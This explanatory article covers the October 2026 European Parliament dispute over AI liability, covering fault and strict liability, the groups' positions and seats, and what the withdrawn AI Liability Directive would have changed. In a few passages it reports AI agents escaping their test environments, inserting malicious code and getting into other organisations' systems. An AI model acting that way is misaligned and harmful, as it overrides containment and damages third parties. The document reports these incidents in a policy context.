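# The October 2026 dispute in the European Parliament over AI liability rules

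## What is AI liability, and which groups disagree about it?

AI liability is the question of who must compensate people for harm caused by artificial intelligence. In October 2026 it divided the political groups in the European Parliament that support Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission (the EU's executive). Socialist and Green members wanted new EU rules, while the centre-right wanted less regulation, as Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). They had no bill to vote on because the Commission had withdrawn its AI Liability Directive a year earlier. That proposal, made in 2022, would have made it easier for people to prove their claims in lawsuits over AI.

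### What an injured person has to prove

Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. In the October debate, a Green MEP (member of the European Parliament) gave the example of a phone charger that explodes and burns its owner's hand. The owner can sue over medical bills and lost wages, and if the court agrees, the defendant pays the owner. The owner probably bought the charger in a shop and has no contract with its manufacturer, so lawyers call a claim against the manufacturer non-contractual. The EU dispute concerns claims of this kind.

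National law ordinarily uses fault-based liability, which the European Parliament, in its summary of the withdrawn proposal, describes as a responsibility to compensate for damage that someone caused intentionally or through a negligent act or omission. The owner therefore has to show that the manufacturer breached a duty of care, perhaps by skipping a heat test, and that this breach caused the burn. The breach is usually much harder to prove than the burn, because the evidence is in the manufacturer's own test logs and emails. A manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution owes nothing under this rule, however bad the injury.

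Under strict liability, the owner must still prove the harm and its cause, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The EU has had a rule like this for products since 1985. Its newest version, the Product Liability Directive of 2024, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. The purpose of the system, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022), is to compensate people who suffer physical injury or property damage because of defective products. The owner must show that the charger was defective, meaning roughly that it was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. An explosion in normal use is nearly enough to prove this, but the owner can still lose if the fire might have started in the phone.

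Much of the argument over AI liability is about the burden of proof, the rule that decides which side must prove a fact and loses if it cannot. The burden normally lies with the person who sues, so if nobody can find out whether the manufacturer ran the heat test, the owner loses. Lawmakers can soften this rule with a rebuttable presumption. Once the owner has proved something easier, for instance that the manufacturer kept no test records, the court presumes that the test was not run unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Lawmakers can also reverse the burden, so that the manufacturer has to prove its own care from the outset. Companies dislike a full reversal much more than a presumption, because every gap in the evidence then counts against them.

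### Why AI makes fault and cause harder to prove

Suppose the charger contains an AI system that has learned from data how much current each battery can take. One night it sends too much current and the battery burns. In its memorandum to the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the European Commission said that the opacity, autonomy and complexity of AI may make it hard for a victim to win a case like this.

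Opacity means that people cannot easily see why the system did what it did. In an ordinary charger, an engineer can look for the failed part or the wrong line of code. A trained model may contain no such line, because its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Even the developer may be unable to explain why the model chose that current on that night. An owner who cannot say what went wrong will have trouble showing that somebody should have prevented it.

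Autonomy makes fault harder to prove, because fault depends on what people and companies did or failed to do. If the system arrived at a setting that no engineer picked or foresaw, the developer can answer that it took reasonable care and that the accident was nobody's fault. The owner then has to find an earlier human decision to blame, such as inadequate testing or the failure to set an upper limit on the current. Causation is also harder to prove, because nobody can fully reconstruct the system's calculation between the decision not to set a limit and the burn, and the defendant can always suggest that the battery would have burned anyway.

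Responsibility is also hard to assign when several companies are involved along the supply chain. One firm may train a general model, another adapt it to batteries, and a third build it into the charger and send out updates. Each can blame the others, and the owner may not know that some of them exist. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist MEP and a lead negotiator of the EU's AI Act, about this problem. Recent incidents with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, have made the problem more pressing because some of the harm occurred during testing, before the developer had put anything on sale.

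The European Commission expected victims to face very high up-front costs and much longer proceedings than in cases without AI, so that some would not sue at all. Hiring an expert to examine a model could easily cost more than a court would award for a burned hand. The Commission was arguing for its own bill, though it cautiously wrote that these features "may" make a claim difficult and that victims "may" give up. Its reasoning is plausible, and it applies even when the AI isn't especially advanced.

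How much AI's opacity matters depends on which kind of liability the victim can use. The charger's owner can rely on strict liability against the manufacturer and need not work out who was careless. Opacity can still make it harder to prove the defect and the cause, though the manufacturer would struggle to argue that a charger that burns people is not defective. A job applicant whom an AI screening tool wrongly rejects has lost salary but has no injury or damaged property. The Commission described product liability as covering certain types of damage, mainly to individuals, whereas national fault-based claims can in principle cover any type of damage and any type of victim, including companies. Leaving aside special rules such as those against discrimination, the applicant has to prove fault, and opacity weakens this kind of claim the most.

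Companies face a similar problem. When an AI system is opaque and the victim is sympathetic, judges may bend existing rules in different ways to reach a fair result. The Commission worried that businesses, especially small firms without in-house lawyers, would then be unable to predict their liability or insure against it. On this view, clear liability rules help defendants as well as victims. The groups in Parliament disagree about whether they would do so in practice.

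### Preventing harm and paying for it

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is a set of safety rules rather than a liability law. It gives companies duties meant to prevent harm, and regulators enforce those duties through orders and fines. The strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which the Act identifies by their use, for example in hiring or medical devices. If a regulator fines the company behind a dangerous system, the money goes to the public purse and not to the injured person. Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026) reports that Benifei made this point before the debate, saying that fines can punish a violation without compensating its victims.

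The Commission called safety and liability "two sides of the same coin", and each does support the other. Safety rules reduce risk without removing it, so some people will get hurt even if every company complies, and liability law lets them seek compensation. A company that expects to pay for injuries also has a financial reason to prevent them. Safety law can also help victims in court. Someone who sues over fault has to identify a duty that the defendant breached, and citing a written duty is easier than persuading a judge that a careful developer would have done more.

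In the October exchanges, the centre-right argued that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. That is reasonable as a claim about preventing harm, but it doesn't fully answer the applicant who lost a job, because the Act has no general scheme for victims to claim compensation. The Product Liability Directive does provide for claims, so a defence of the current law has to rely more heavily on that directive.

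### How the EU makes a law

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission proposes a law, then the Parliament and the Council amend it and must agree on one text. Voters elect members of the Parliament directly, and national governments vote in the Council. The AI Liability Directive followed this procedure, which gives the two institutions equal standing (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023). To pass the Council, a law of this type needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

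MEPs cannot propose legislation themselves, but they can ask the Commission to do so, and they have already done this on AI liability. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, its public file on the proposal, a 2020 resolution called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right group, wrote the resolution, so tougher AI liability had some centre-right support from the start. In 2022 the Commission proposed a milder law that would only ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims, leaving strict liability for a possible second stage. The Commission can withdraw a proposal before Parliament and the Council have adopted it, and it withdrew this one in October 2025.

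A law of this kind can be a regulation or a directive. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly, word for word, in every member state. A directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own legislation by a deadline. The choice matters for liability because long-standing national rules on fault and damages differ greatly, and by default the law of the country where the damage occurs governs the claim. A company that sells its charger throughout the EU therefore faces 27 liability regimes.

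The European Commission chose a directive because states could easily fit it into those regimes, and because governments are reluctant to let the EU rewrite their private law. However, the 27 national versions of a directive can diverge. A September 2024 study for the Parliament instead recommended a regulation covering software in general, to keep the market from fragmenting. Anyone who now asks for "a new liability law" has to choose between a directive and a regulation, which is a much bigger request.

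### The groups and their seats

MEPs sit in political groups of like-minded parties from different countries. Four of these groups matter most in this dispute. The seat numbers below are for the current 720-member Parliament and come from *European Parliament seat projection (December 2026)* (Müller, 2026).

| Group | Political position | Seats | Relation to von der Leyen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (European People's Party) | Centre-right | 185 | Her own political family |
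| S&D (Socialists and Democrats) | Centre-left | 135 | Core partner |
| Renew (Renew Europe) | Liberal | 78 | Core partner |
| Greens (Greens/European Free Alliance) | Green | 53 | Backed her in 2024, outside the core |

A majority of all members is 361. Many votes need only a majority of those who take part, so the threshold is often lower.

The EPP, S&D and Renew, the three groups usually meant by von der Leyen's majority, together have 398 seats. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Europe after the elections* called it a nominal majority, which seems the right word. *The Centre Is Holding* (2026), a Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (Sieps) study of 5,282 recorded votes, points out that the Parliament has no fixed government and opposition and that majorities form issue by issue. It found that the EPP still works mainly with S&D and Renew, and often with the Greens.

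The Greens' position is a little awkward. They supported von der Leyen's re-election in a secret ballot in July 2024, but according to the Jacques Delors Institute (2025), only about half of them voted for her full team of commissioners that November, along with members of the conservative ECR group, which sits to the EPP's right. Parliament approved the team by 370 votes to 282, with 36 abstentions. The three core groups had won 401 seats in that year's election, so even with outside support, the Commission received about thirty fewer votes than those groups had seats. Seat totals are therefore at best a rough guide to how a vote will go.

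S&D and the Greens, the groups that pressed for new liability rules in October, have 188 seats between them, three more than the EPP. With all of Renew and the 45 members of the Left group, they would have 311, which is 50 short of a majority of all members. The EPP has more options. It could reach 382 with the three groups to its right, without any votes from S&D or Renew, a possibility that the Jacques Delors Institute described as new to this Parliament.

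Sources disagree about how often the EPP uses that option. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, observed that S&D and parts of Renew are often outvoted, and that on migration the EPP has sided more with two of the right-wing groups than with its official partners. Sieps found that the old centre still decides most votes. Both can be true, since CEPS describes the most contested files and Sieps the whole record. But Sieps also named business policy among the areas where the EPP's ability to seek votes from groups to its right has strengthened its bargaining position, and AI liability is plausibly such a file. Relations have since worsened, and in November 2026 S&D and Renew suspended their coalition talks with the EPP (Euronews, *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP*, 2026).

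## What was said in the debate of 22 October 2026?

The debate in Strasbourg on 22 October 2026 was about how to govern AI worldwide, and liability was one of several issues members raised. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, asked the Commission to bring back the withdrawn directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a broader law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. In the centre-right EPP, Arba Kokalari opposed more regulation, while Axel Voss called for liability requirements as part of an international inspection system. Parliament did not vote on any of these ideas after the debate.

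### The weeks before the debate

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had put advanced AI on the agenda in her annual State of the Union speech to Parliament on 16 September. She announced that the EU would bring AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier", as Stanciuc reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026). The phrase means slowing the development of the most capable models. It echoed an essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

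Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI governance, summarised von der Leyen's reasons in his interview with Jahangir. She had warned that more capable models could enable hacking on an unprecedented level, and had spoken of agents that escape their environments and insert malicious code. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries. MEPs gave the speech a mixed response. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptical MEPs pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe.

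These were all proposals for preventing harm. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Voss, who belongs to von der Leyen's own German party, the CDU, told a Politico podcast that her speech was not ambitious enough on digital policy and complained that AI liability had been neglected since the start of the Commission's term. The newsletter also cites a New York Times report that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, because doing so could be costly if other countries did not follow.

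Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, sounded more certain. On 9 October she said the EU's existing AI rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Five days later, in a keynote speech at the International AI Summit in Dublin, she repeatedly called the AI Act enough to address the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir. She had some grounds for confidence, because since 2 August the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, has been able to demand information from developers and fine them. It had already sent requests to several companies, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

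However, Virkkunen was talking about controlling the risk, not compensation, and even that claim was in dispute. Soares reported in September that legal experts were questioning how far the regulators' powers extend when a model leaves a controlled test and reaches real systems.

Some MEPs had meanwhile asked in writing for the directive's revival. Soares traces this demand to written question E-10-2026-003743. MEPs use written questions to make the Commission explain itself on the record, and it should normally reply within six weeks. The Commission does not have to propose a law in response, so a written question is a much weaker instrument than the resolution that Parliament adopted on AI liability in 2020.

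### A debate about global rules

The agenda item concerned foreign policy. *Plenary round-up* (2026), a summary of the session by the Parliament's research service (EPRS), lists "the need to strengthen global governance of artificial intelligence" under international relations, alongside the EU's partnership with the UK and its support for the International Criminal Court. The Socialists and Democrats named the same subject for the debate in their statement *S&Ds on AI governance* (2026).

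Press coverage could give a different impression of the debate. In Politico, Pieter Haeck described it as a fracture in von der Leyen's coalition. Stanciuc, who drew on Haeck's report, wrote that the question was whether AI companies should answer for the harm their models cause, but added that the debate centred on a global framework. Soares devoted most of her article to international cooperation and treated liability as a related domestic dispute. There was a disagreement over liability, but it wasn't about pending legislation, since the Commission had formally withdrawn its proposal on 6 October 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* records.

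Members mostly agreed on the official subject. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, spoke for the Commission and argued that the EU had to work with other countries because AI crosses borders. He listed forums where governments already discuss AI, including the G7, the G20, the OECD and a network of national AI safety and security institutes. He wanted countries to evaluate and verify models together and to review one another's findings.

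Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Renew group, said that Europe had to start talking to people it disagrees with, and that this meant China. He also wanted talks with the United States, whose representatives he described as "sometimes allies". McNamara was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI omnibus, the 2026 law that simplified parts of the AI Act and postponed others, but the remarks that Soares quotes were about diplomacy.

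Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" modelled on arms control. He proposed to build it on the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, and to make the rules binding on the United States and China as well. This would go well beyond the G7's code of conduct, which is voluntary and which China, not a G7 member, had no part in drafting. A few weeks earlier, as Uuk reported, Virkkunen had acknowledged that the US government opposes international regulation because it fears for innovation, but she had promised to keep seeking an agreement.

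Alexandra Geese, another German Green, argued that companies could not be trusted to restrain themselves. She said technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to Amodei's essay, which von der Leyen had echoed in September. Geese also cited former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who had warned that financial incentives lead AI companies to avoid oversight. If they are right, even a chief executive's sincere promise to slow down is a poor basis for public policy.

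The same distrust could support a case for liability, but the reports of the debate do not show Geese or Lagodinsky making one. Lagodinsky had defended the directive earlier, in the opinion piece *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (Lagodinsky, 2025). He was replying to the worry that more liability rules would stifle innovation and investment, and he thought the Commission would stifle both by scrapping the directive.

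### Two different requests for liability rules

The demand for new EU liability rules came from Agius Saliba and van Sparrentak, who asked for different things. Stanciuc reported that Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the S&D group, called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the legislation forward. The Commission would have to make a new proposal, even if it changed little in the old text, because that text is no longer before Parliament and the Council.

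Agius Saliba's request was fairly modest, since the directive would only have eased the burden of proof, but he presented it as part of a stand against the power of large technology companies. He rejected self-regulation and proposed a Global Forum with the United States, China and other technological powers. He also criticised plans to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data, a day after the Council had agreed its position on data rules.

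His group also opposed reopening the AI Act or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to Uuk, other MEPs had proposed putting liability provisions into the AI Act itself. The Socialists could hardly support that without reopening a law they had promised to defend, which would give other groups a chance to weaken it. A separate liability law avoids this problem, which may be part of the directive's appeal to them.

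Van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, wanted a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI, because several AI agents had recently got into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as the New York Times noted in the report that Uuk cites. Agius Saliba said that technology should be safe if a company develops or deploys it and brings it to the European market. That principle may not cover a company that loses control of a model during an internal test, because the company may not have brought anything to the market yet. Van Sparrentak's wording clearly covers that case.

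Van Sparrentak blamed reckless companies rather than the technology, and compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which she said nobody would call innovative. The comparison works well for products that people buy, but less well for the testing of AI, because a charger that explodes in its maker's laboratory has not reached a customer. It also describes strict liability, which the new Product Liability Directive already extends to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. She therefore needs another argument for the part of her proposal that is new, and the agent incidents provide a better one.

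Van Sparrentak's proposal is less hostile to the industry than it sounded in the chamber, since Altman has floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. She also told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" Donald Trump. Stanciuc instead attributes the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, which it might have pursued under any American president.

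### The disagreement inside the EPP

Kokalari, a Swedish member who led work on the AI omnibus with McNamara, spoke most plainly against new rules. She said it felt as if the Greens and Socialists lived on "a completely different planet" when they called for more regulation while European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. In her view, Europe can shape global rules only if it also leads in developing AI. She also claimed that the AI Act is already a full rulebook.

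The argument about influence is a serious one, because a country with no AI industry has little to offer in negotiations. But it does not address compensation, and "full" overstates the rules that companies face today. Parts of the AI Act are not yet in force, and the omnibus on which she was a lead negotiator delayed a core part of it.

Lagodinsky answered Kokalari with reports of agents escaping their test environments and of increasingly sophisticated hacking. They were partly arguing about different things. Kokalari was worried about the cost of rules to European firms, and Lagodinsky about the danger from models that mostly come from outside Europe. Even if both are right, that doesn't settle who should compensate a victim.

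Voss proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Soares lists the regime's elements as mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market, incident notification and liability requirements. Neither side's summary of the debate captures this position well. Voss, an EPP member, was therefore calling for liability rules in the same debate in which Kokalari dismissed calls for more regulation.

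The nuclear model suits inspection better than liability. The IAEA doesn't compensate anyone, and governments settled who pays for nuclear accidents in separate treaties, such as the Vienna Convention of 1963, which makes the operator of an installation liable without proof of fault. Voss may have something similar in mind for AI, since his 2020 resolution took the same approach to high-risk systems. But an international arrangement is a far more distant prospect than a new directive, because it would need the agreement of governments outside the EU, some of which oppose international regulation altogether.

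Voss has also wanted EU rules for some time. In January 2025, when he was responsible for the AI liability directive in Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, he defended it as a way to bring together 27 different national liability laws, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. His own group might have liked this argument, since it was about making things simpler for companies. Later that year, he and the Socialist Brando Benifei wrote to von der Leyen and two commissioners to propose updating the directive and including it in the next digital simplification package, Agence Europe reported in *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*.

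Voss's dissent shows that support for AI liability crosses group lines, but it is much less clear how far that support extends inside the EPP. The group had opposed the directive in a committee opinion in 2025, and Kokalari's speech was closer to that position than Voss's was. It would be a mistake to count the EPP as unanimous, and probably a bigger one to treat Voss as leading a large faction without evidence that other members would vote with him.

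### Síkela's defence of the withdrawal

Síkela had to answer for a decision outside his portfolio. He told members that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward". He said that Parliament and the Council had not agreed and that nobody expected them to do so soon. This is consistent with the Commission's work programme of February 2025, in which it gave the lack of a foreseeable agreement as its reason.

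The Commission has also offered other explanations. Euronews (2025) reported that in April 2025 Virkkunen told a parliamentary committee that she preferred regulations to directives for the sake of a single market. She also wanted to implement the AI Act fully before proposing anything new. Síkela mentioned neither reason in the passages that Soares quotes.

The difference matters to anyone who hopes for a new proposal. If reluctant governments were the whole problem, a Commission that had supported the directive could try again once the Council changed its mind. Virkkunen's reasons would still apply. Her preference for regulations is an argument against the old directive, but not against a liability regulation. She also wanted the AI Act to be in full operation first, which now implies a longer wait because the omnibus has since postponed part of the Act. Síkela's account is therefore more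 encouraging for the Socialists and Greens than Virkkunen's, even though he gave it to defend the withdrawal.

Síkela also said that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. His claim was more careful than Kokalari's because he named the directive, under which victims can sue, and because "certain aspects" left room for others that current law does not cover, such as the problems of proof that Benifei had raised before the debate. In his reported remarks, he did not commit the Commission to dealing with them.

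### Renew's position and the missing vote

The Socialists and Greens would need Renew's votes, but the reports of the debate quote no Renew member on liability. The group had earlier been critical of the directive. According to Agence Europe, a Liberal MEP called it "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic" in the January 2025 discussion. She said many of the stakeholders she had met knew of no case that existing law would not cover. A month later, Renew joined the EPP and the Patriots, a group further to the right, to reject the directive in an internal market committee opinion, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

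There is a small sign that some Renew Europe members are now less sure that current law already covers every known case. On 10 November 2026 the group held a seminar on gaps in the EU laws that protect children online, titled *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026). But holding a seminar does not commit the group to a bill, and it could respond to harm from chatbots with stricter safety rules for children while leaving liability law alone. It is too early to count Renew among the supporters of a new directive.

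The October session also produced no vote that could show the group's position. EPRS reports votes on subjects such as the Erasmus+ programme, chemicals and passenger rights, but it mentions AI governance only as a debate. Parliament adopted a resolution on AI on 12 November, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions. That text came from separate work on how AI affects democracy and the EU's institutions, and the Constitutional Affairs Committee had backed it before the October debate. In it, members called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The newspaper does not list liability among the demands, so the vote is evidence of support for global rules but not for a new right to compensation.

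## What would the withdrawn AI Liability Directive have changed?

The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to win a lawsuit over harm caused by AI when someone was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, they would also have presumed that a company's fault led to the system's harmful output. Claimants would still have had to prove the rest of their case, usually including the fault itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission Services analysis of the links* (2024), a note for national governments, the directive would only have helped victims with claims they already had under other laws, without creating a new right to compensation.

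### Who could have sued, and for what

The proposal covered non-contractual, fault-based claims for damage caused by an AI system. Under Article 2, the damage had to come from the system's output or from its failure to produce an output when it should have, as when a diagnostic system misses a tumour. People, companies and public bodies could sue as victims, and so could a victim's heirs or an insurer that had paid the victim and taken over the claim. Article 6 would have allowed representative actions on behalf of many victims, which matter most when each victim's loss is less than the cost of hiring an expert.

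Anyone at fault could have been a defendant, and the Commission's staff even mentioned hackers. The most likely defendants were the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name (the provider) and the organisation that uses the system in its work (the deployer). In one of the staff's examples, a street-cleaning robot hits a pram and injures the child. The parents could have used the directive to sue the cleaning company if its fault contributed to the accident. If the robot had damaged a company's car, that company could also have used the directive, whereas only natural persons can claim under the Product Liability Directive.

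The European Commission's proposal did not cover cases in which a person makes the decision and the AI system only supplies information or advice. The Commission reasoned that the harm can then be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than without AI. This reasoning makes sense for a doctor who weighs a system's suggestion against her own examination of the patient, but it is less convincing for a recruiter who approves hundreds of automated rejections without opening the applications. The exclusion would have given defendants a reason to argue that a human made the decision.

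### Disclosure of evidence

The AI Act requires companies to document and log their high-risk systems, but it gives an injured person no right to see those records. Article 3 of the directive would have let a court order a provider or deployer to disclose them, even before the victim had sued anyone. The victim would first have had to ask the company for the records and be refused, and then give the court enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible.

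The court could order disclosure only of evidence that was necessary and proportionate, such as the parts of a data set that would show a breach of the AI Act. It had to consider trade secrets and could limit who saw them. It could also order a company to preserve evidence, such as logs the company would otherwise delete. Once a lawsuit was under way, the claimant could seek records from a company that was not a defendant, but only after making every proportionate attempt to get them from the defendant.

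If a defendant had disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence about whether it had breached a duty of care, the court would have presumed the breach unless the defendant proved otherwise. Refusing the victim's original request for the evidence would not have triggered this presumption, since the victim could still have asked a court for an order.

Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, welcomed the pre-trial stage because it would let people find out whether they had a case before paying for a full lawsuit. But in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022), he also identified several weaknesses. Companies write AI Act documentation for engineers and regulators, so claimants and judges would often need a paid expert to interpret it. A company that had never kept the required records might have nothing to disclose, so Hacker wanted the disclosure duty to cover records the company should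 have had.

Hacker was also worried about the plausibility test. Discrimination law has a similar threshold, and gathering enough evidence to meet it often overwhelms claimants. He proposed that evidence of the damage and of an AI system's involvement should be enough to obtain disclosure, except when the claimant was a competitor who might be seeking trade secrets. This seems sensible, because the people who most need disclosure are those who know least about what went wrong.

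His main objection was that disclosure applied only to high-risk systems. The Commission had set this limit to avoid indirectly imposing record-keeping that the AI Act doesn't require for other systems. The limit is understandable, but it would have left someone harmed by an ordinary chatbot unable to use the disclosure rule.

### The presumption of causation

In a fault-based claim over AI, the claimant has to link the defendant's fault to the system's output, and that output to the damage. With the charger whose AI system burns a battery, the fault might be that the provider trained the system on poor data, the output is the excessive current, and the damage is the burn. Article 4 would have helped only with the link between the fault and the output, which is the hardest part to prove when the model is opaque.

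To get the presumption, the claimant would have had to prove fault, unless the court had already presumed it because the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order. The fault would have had to be a breach of an EU or national legal duty that was directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. A provider's failure to file paperwork with a regulator would therefore not have triggered the presumption in a claim over a physical injury.

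It also had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output. The Commission's example was a system that causes damage while someone is operating it outside its permitted area. The article did not say who had to establish this likelihood, and Hacker thought member states could leave it to the courts to investigate. Finally, the claimant had to prove that the output caused the damage. Hacker expected this to be the easiest part because, for example, proving that too much electric current burned someone's hand is no harder when an AI system set the current.

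For high-risk systems, the Commission's proposal would have applied the presumption against a provider only if the claimant showed a breach of the AI Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action. A claimant suing a deployer could have shown that it ignored the instructions for use or fed the system irrelevant data, and could also have relied on other duties of care.

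The court would not have applied the presumption to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. The Commission hoped this exception would encourage companies to keep good records and disclose them. The exception could have hurt a claimant who had won a disclosure order, because the provider could argue that the documents made the presumption unnecessary. The claimant's best reply would probably have been that the documents were of little use without an expert to interpret them.

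For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. The claimant would not have had to explain how the system worked or why it was opaque. A breach of any relevant duty of care would have counted, such as negligently failing to train a car-insurance pricing system on relevant data. Private users would have had more protection. In Hacker's example, someone who simply switched on an AI lawnmower would not face the presumption, but someone who put it on a gravel path, where it threw a stone at a pedestrian, might.

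The defendant could always have rebutted the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gave the example of proving that the damage had a different cause. A provider with poor training data could have retrained the system on better data and shown that the output stayed the same. The provider would have had to pay for that work, whereas without the presumption the claimant would have needed an expert to prove that better data would have changed the output. Hacker counted this saving as a real benefit to victims, though they would still have had to pay experts to prove the breach.

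### What the directive left alone

The directive did not define fault, damage or causation. National law would also still have determined how certain a court must be, how several wrongdoers share liability, how much compensation a victim receives and how long the victim has to sue. These matters can decide a case. German law, for example, generally does not compensate purely financial loss caused by negligence, and the directive would not have changed that.

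Member states could also have kept or introduced rules more favourable to claimants, including strict liability or a full reversal of the burden of proof. The directive would therefore have set a minimum level of protection for claimants across the EU, but only partly harmonised the 27 national liability laws.

The Commission considered going further. In its public consultation, which drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most business respondents thought strict liability disproportionate, and businesses also warned against shifting the burden of proof completely. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions, which it considered the least intrusive tool. It argued that fully reversing the burden of proof would expose companies to higher liability risks and might hold back innovation.

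Article 5 left strict liability to a review five years after the deadline for national implementation. Member states would have had two years to implement the directive, so the review would have come about seven years after it entered into force. The Commission would then have considered strict liability for the operators of certain systems and the need for insurance. It said it was waiting because national legal traditions differ and because AI products that could endanger the public at large were not yet widely available. The second reason was a judgement about the market in 2022, so anyone proposing a new law would have to reassess it.

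### The July 2024 update

After the EU adopted the AI Act, the Commission's staff sent governments a revised text, *Updated version in light of changes in the AI Act* (2024). Most changes aligned the wording with the Act, for example by replacing "user" with "deployer". The substantive changes concerned deployers of high-risk systems. Their input data now had to be sufficiently representative as well as relevant, and failing to monitor a system, or to suspend it where appropriate, became a separate ground for the presumption.

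*Updated AI liability proposal sent to EU legislators, with some significant changes* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the new wording might significantly expand deployers' liability. This was probably true of the data requirement, but the change on monitoring looks smaller because the 2022 text already covered deployers that failed to monitor or suspend a system in line with its instructions.

The European Commission's *Commission Services considerations on the possible substantive amendments to the AILD* (2024) raised further possible changes without taking a position on them. Under these changes, the presumption would expressly cover a deployer's duty to assign competent people to oversee a system, a provider's duty to investigate the causes of a risk, and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the large models that companies build into many different products. The revised text included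 none of these additions.

The question about general-purpose models matters for the companies that MEPs criticised in October. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's staff described such duties as protecting society rather than addressing individual harm. The presumption applied only when the breached duty was directly intended to protect against the victim's damage, so if courts had agreed with the staff, a developer's breach of these duties would not have triggered it. Hacker later proposed extending the directive to general-purpose AI in a study for the Parliament, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024).

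### A rejected job applicant, without the directive

Suppose a woman applies for a job and the employer's AI screening system gives her CV a low score. The system automatically rejects her, and nobody reads her application. The provider trained the system mostly on men's CVs, so it underrates women. She loses the salary she would have earned. The system is high-risk under the AI Act. The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination or her lost salary.

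Her better claim is against the employer, under discrimination law. EU directives prohibit discrimination in hiring on six grounds, including gender, even if it is accidental, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023). The employer is liable to her even if the provider caused the bias, though it may later try to sue the provider.

A woman rejected for a job after an AI system scored her must first present prima facie evidence, meaning enough to suggest that discrimination occurred. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate, as *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) explains. This shift in the burden of proof is more generous than the directive's presumption, but she may never have enough evidence to trigger it if all she has is a rejection email and no figures on how the system scored other women. Such systems are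 so opaque that people struggle even to assess whether they have suffered discrimination, according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025).

Under the EU Court of Justice's *Meister* ruling, which Hacker cites, she has no right to the employer's information, but if the employer refuses to provide it, the court hearing her case may count that in her favour. According to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a lack of transparency can even justify shifting the burden of proof to the employer, though national law decides when. If the burden shifts, the employer can still win by showing that gender did not cause the difference in scores, or it can argue that the system pursued a legitimate aim in a necessary and proportionate way.

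The AI Act offers her a little help with the evidence. Under Article 86, she can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Commission's staff pointed out that this explanation does not include how the system arrived at its output, so she might learn that a low score led to her rejection but not why the score was low.

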